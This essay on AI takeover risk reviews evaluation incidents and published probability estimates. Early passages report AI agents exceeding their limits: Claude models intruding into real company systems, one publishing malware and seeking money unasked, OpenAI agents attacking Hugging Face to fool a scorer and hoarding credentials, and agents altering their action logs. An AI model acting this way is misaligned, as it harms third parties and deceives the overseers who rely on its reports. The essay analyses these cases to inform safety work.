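OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into real systems in six of them. The models had been told that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment.

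The human lapses are clearer here than in OpenAI's case. Nobody had properly checked whether the machines could reach the internet, and nobody monitored the runs live. Anthropic did not discover the earliest incident, from April, until July. The instructions also put no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information. A model that breaks into a computer because somebody asked it to, and believes it is in a simulation, may be causing harm without knowing it, which would be a mistake rather than misalignment under Google DeepMind's scheme.

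Mistakes don't explain everything, however, because the three models responded differently when they saw signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Response to signs that the target was real | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on | Took passwords and other credentials, and reached several hundred rows of a company's data |
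| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not | Published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems |
| An unreleased research model | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped | Had already broken into one company's application |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the program would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the setting was staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. It also tried to get money to pay for a phone number for an account it needed. Nobody had asked it to raise money. It sought money as a means to its assigned task, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

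Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the beginning of each attack, but less so for Opus 4.7 after it recognised that the systems belonged to a real company. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A human employee who made the same guess would be expected to ask before going further.

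The newest model stopped, which is encouraging, but there were only three incidents, each in a different test, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from them. The model's decision to stop also depended on noticing that the target was real.

METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, and refers to an incident report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. So the behaviour doesn't seem to be limited to OpenAI's internal model, though these incidents don't show how common it is.

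### What the human lapses don't prove

If Anthropic had cut off the internet connection, its models couldn't have broken into anyone's systems through it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in May or June. But we can't conclude from these two cases that careful people could prevent every incident of this kind.

If 95% of large AI testing programmes contained a serious human lapse, investigators would find a lapse in about 95% of harmful incidents, even if lapses had no effect on how often agents did harm. To learn how much lapses matter, investigators would have to compare careless programmes with careful ones. OpenAI's experiments with its safeguards are better evidence than its list of missed warnings because they involve this kind of comparison.

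Even the large improvement in those experiments might not be enough. If 700 agents would have joined an attack without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. The number might be much lower, because many agents joined only after others had persuaded them. But a single agent started the main message board, so when agents can share discoveries, developers have to worry about the worst-behaved agent as well as the average one.

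The incidents that people can explain are also a biased sample, because an agent that wanted to deceive people, and was good at it, might leave no incident to investigate. Investigators understood what OpenAI's agents were doing largely because the agents reasoned in words that people could read. METR found that agents had altered the records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations it found were small and obvious tests, and in the cases it examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

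Someone who thinks the danger comes from people could reply that careful developers wouldn't run agents whose reasoning they couldn't read. That sensible rule would probably prevent many disasters, but it only works if the reasoning people read determines the agent's behaviour. Even careful people would still have to find out whether it does.

### What today's agents don't prove

The attack on Hugging Face is also weak evidence that a superintelligence would overthrow humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test. They interfered with each other's work, ignored each other's requests to wait, and spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the attack produced nothing that helped them fool the scorer, though many of their runs had also ended by then.

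More capable agents would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but that could help or harm people. An agent that understood the situation better might have submitted its answer in the first few hours and left Hugging Face alone. It might instead have understood that OpenAI wanted an honest attempt and reported that its task was impossible. Or it might have cheated so discreetly that nobody noticed. The incident can't show which of these is most likely, because that depends on what more capable agents will want.

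It does support the more modest claim that trained agents can seek power as a means to an end, even one as unimportant as a test score. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Thorstad's distinction still applies, because none of the agents sought enough power to threaten humanity, or seems to have had such power as a goal.

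OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It fits what Christiano and Marks hope for, which is that weaker systems will misbehave in ways that people can survive and learn from. Afterwards OpenAI locked away the model responsible, paused some of its training, and began to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken. But its first repair, in early July, also followed a warning, and it removed the message board but not the agents' tendency to build one. Careful people would take such warnings more seriously, but they would still have to notice what a repair had failed to fix.

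### Greenblatt's range

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later took part in the Hugging Face investigation, estimated how much human effort would change the risk of an AI takeover. His post *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* sets out five plans for situations with less and less willingness to deal with the danger. According to a published summary of the post, he puts the risk at 7% for Plan A, which requires the most political will, and 75% for Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, institutions offer little support, but a small team inside a company has some computing power to use on reducing the risk.

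If these figures are right, moving from the worst situation to the best would remove about nine-tenths of the risk. That is a strong reason for companies and governments to behave better. But the remaining 7% chance of a takeover would still be enormous. Few people would accept an airline whose flights crashed that often, even if its competitors' flights crashed ten times as often.

The 7% estimate assumes strong political will, but that doesn't mean people have removed nearly all their faults or can wait as long as they like. The risk for a careful humanity could be well below 7%. It could also be higher than people expect, if the last few percent come mainly from limits that good conduct can't change. Greenblatt's figures combine faults and limits, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining risk comes from each.

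The summary recommends concentrating on Plans C and D. That makes sense if extra effort is most likely to be useful in the situations they describe, and it doesn't require believing the exact percentages.

### Carlsmith's estimate, reworked

Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the chance that highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. This makes it easier to see where human conduct might contribute to the risk.

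The first two premises were that people would be able to build such systems by 2070 (65%) and would have strong incentives to do so (80%). Multiplying all six probabilities gave about 5%. If we grant the first two, the remaining four give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

The last column of the table is an invented reworking for careful people, who would be much less likely to deploy a misaligned system.

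| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | With careful deployment |
|---|---|---|
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that people would still find attractive to deploy | 40% | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
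| All four | 9.9% | 1.5% |

Careful deployment removes about 85% of the risk in this example by lowering the second factor, which depends most obviously on what people choose to do. But lowering it to 10% assumes that careful people can usually tell when a system is misaligned. If many misaligned systems passed every check, the factor might fall only to 30%, and the result would be 4.6%. How much the risk falls therefore depends on how good the checks are as well as on how much people care about them.

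Careful people might reduce the other factors too. If they spent decades on research before building anything, the chance that alignment was still so difficult might fall from 40% to 20%, which would lower the 1.5% to about 0.8%. They might also contain the damage better. But the calculation covers only systems that seek power, so it omits some other ways to lose control, such as gradually handing over too many decisions.

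Carlsmith soon revised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he left the first two premises unchanged, the product of the last four would have to be more than 19%, about twice his original figure for them. Cutting the second factor in the same proportion as before would then leave about 3%. No AI takeover had occurred in the meantime, so the revision shows how much one careful person's judgement of the same question can change.

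None of these figures is quite the risk people would face if superintelligence were built. Carlsmith's systems must be very capable, but not all of them need to outperform people in virtually every domain. A superintelligence might make some of his later premises more likely, particularly the one about the damage growing until people can't recover.

### How humanity might survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) examine the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They consider four ways this argument might fail. Technical obstacles could stop AI from becoming so powerful, or people could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI did arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so.

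Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these protections fail. Cappelen and his co-authors compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where the next slice can cover a hole in the one before. If each protection has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance of working, it is about 66%. So people who disagree moderately about each protection can reach very different estimates of the total risk.

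If somebody has already built a superintelligence, the first two protections have failed, and only good goals and oversight are left. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 25% instead of 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 81% instead of 66%. The 25% and 81% are conditional on a superintelligence having been built, whereas the 6% and 66% were total risks.

A careful humanity could always choose the ban. If it built a superintelligence anyway, it would presumably have good reason to trust the two remaining protections, alignment and oversight. Suppose it had raised the chance that each would work to 90%. The risk would be 1% if oversight worked just as well when alignment had failed. But if both relied on the same mistaken theory of how the system thinks, oversight might work only half the time when alignment had failed, and the risk would be 5%.

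Rory Svarc, replying to the paper, doubts that its second premise has enough support, because agents' tendency to seek power may not lead them to destroy humanity, and threats can keep even hostile parties from attacking. Cappelen and colleagues answer that people may be unable to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that the systems would have thousands of years to go wrong, and that countries might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe in that time.

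The first answer is stronger, because fear of retaliation might restrain countries but not a superintelligence. The second relies on small risks adding up over a very long time, which would happen with countries as well as machines. Neither establishes that extremely powerful systems would want to destroy anyone.

### What surveys can add

Surveys rarely separate the danger that people will lose control of AI from the danger that people will misuse it. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

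The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But if a change in wording can double the median when it shouldn't raise it at all, the answers can't be precise measurements of what researchers believe. The survey also asked how worried people were about various kinds of misuse, but it didn't ask for the probability that misuse would end in extinction, and that probability can't be found by subtracting one answer from another.

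AI risk specialists and skilled forecasters also disagree about the danger. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups still differed by a factor of about eight after months of discussing such questions, with rewards for persuading each other.

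A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. A weather forecaster can check this within a few months. Nobody can check it for forecasts of an AI takeover, because no takeover has happened, and a single one might leave nobody alive to check. Greenblatt's 7%, Carlsmith's 5% and the survey medians therefore have no track record. They summarise what informed people find plausible, and giving a figure to a decimal place doesn't make it better tested.

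Comparisons within one person's estimates may be more useful than the estimates themselves, since a gloomy forecaster will probably be gloomy about every case. Even a reader who would halve all of Greenblatt's figures can see from them that he thinks effort matters a great deal, though not whether he is right. Forecasters could build a record on smaller questions, such as how often agents will leave their test environments next year with and without monitoring. Those who did well would deserve more trust in their forecasts about the next generation of systems, though perhaps not much more about a superintelligence.
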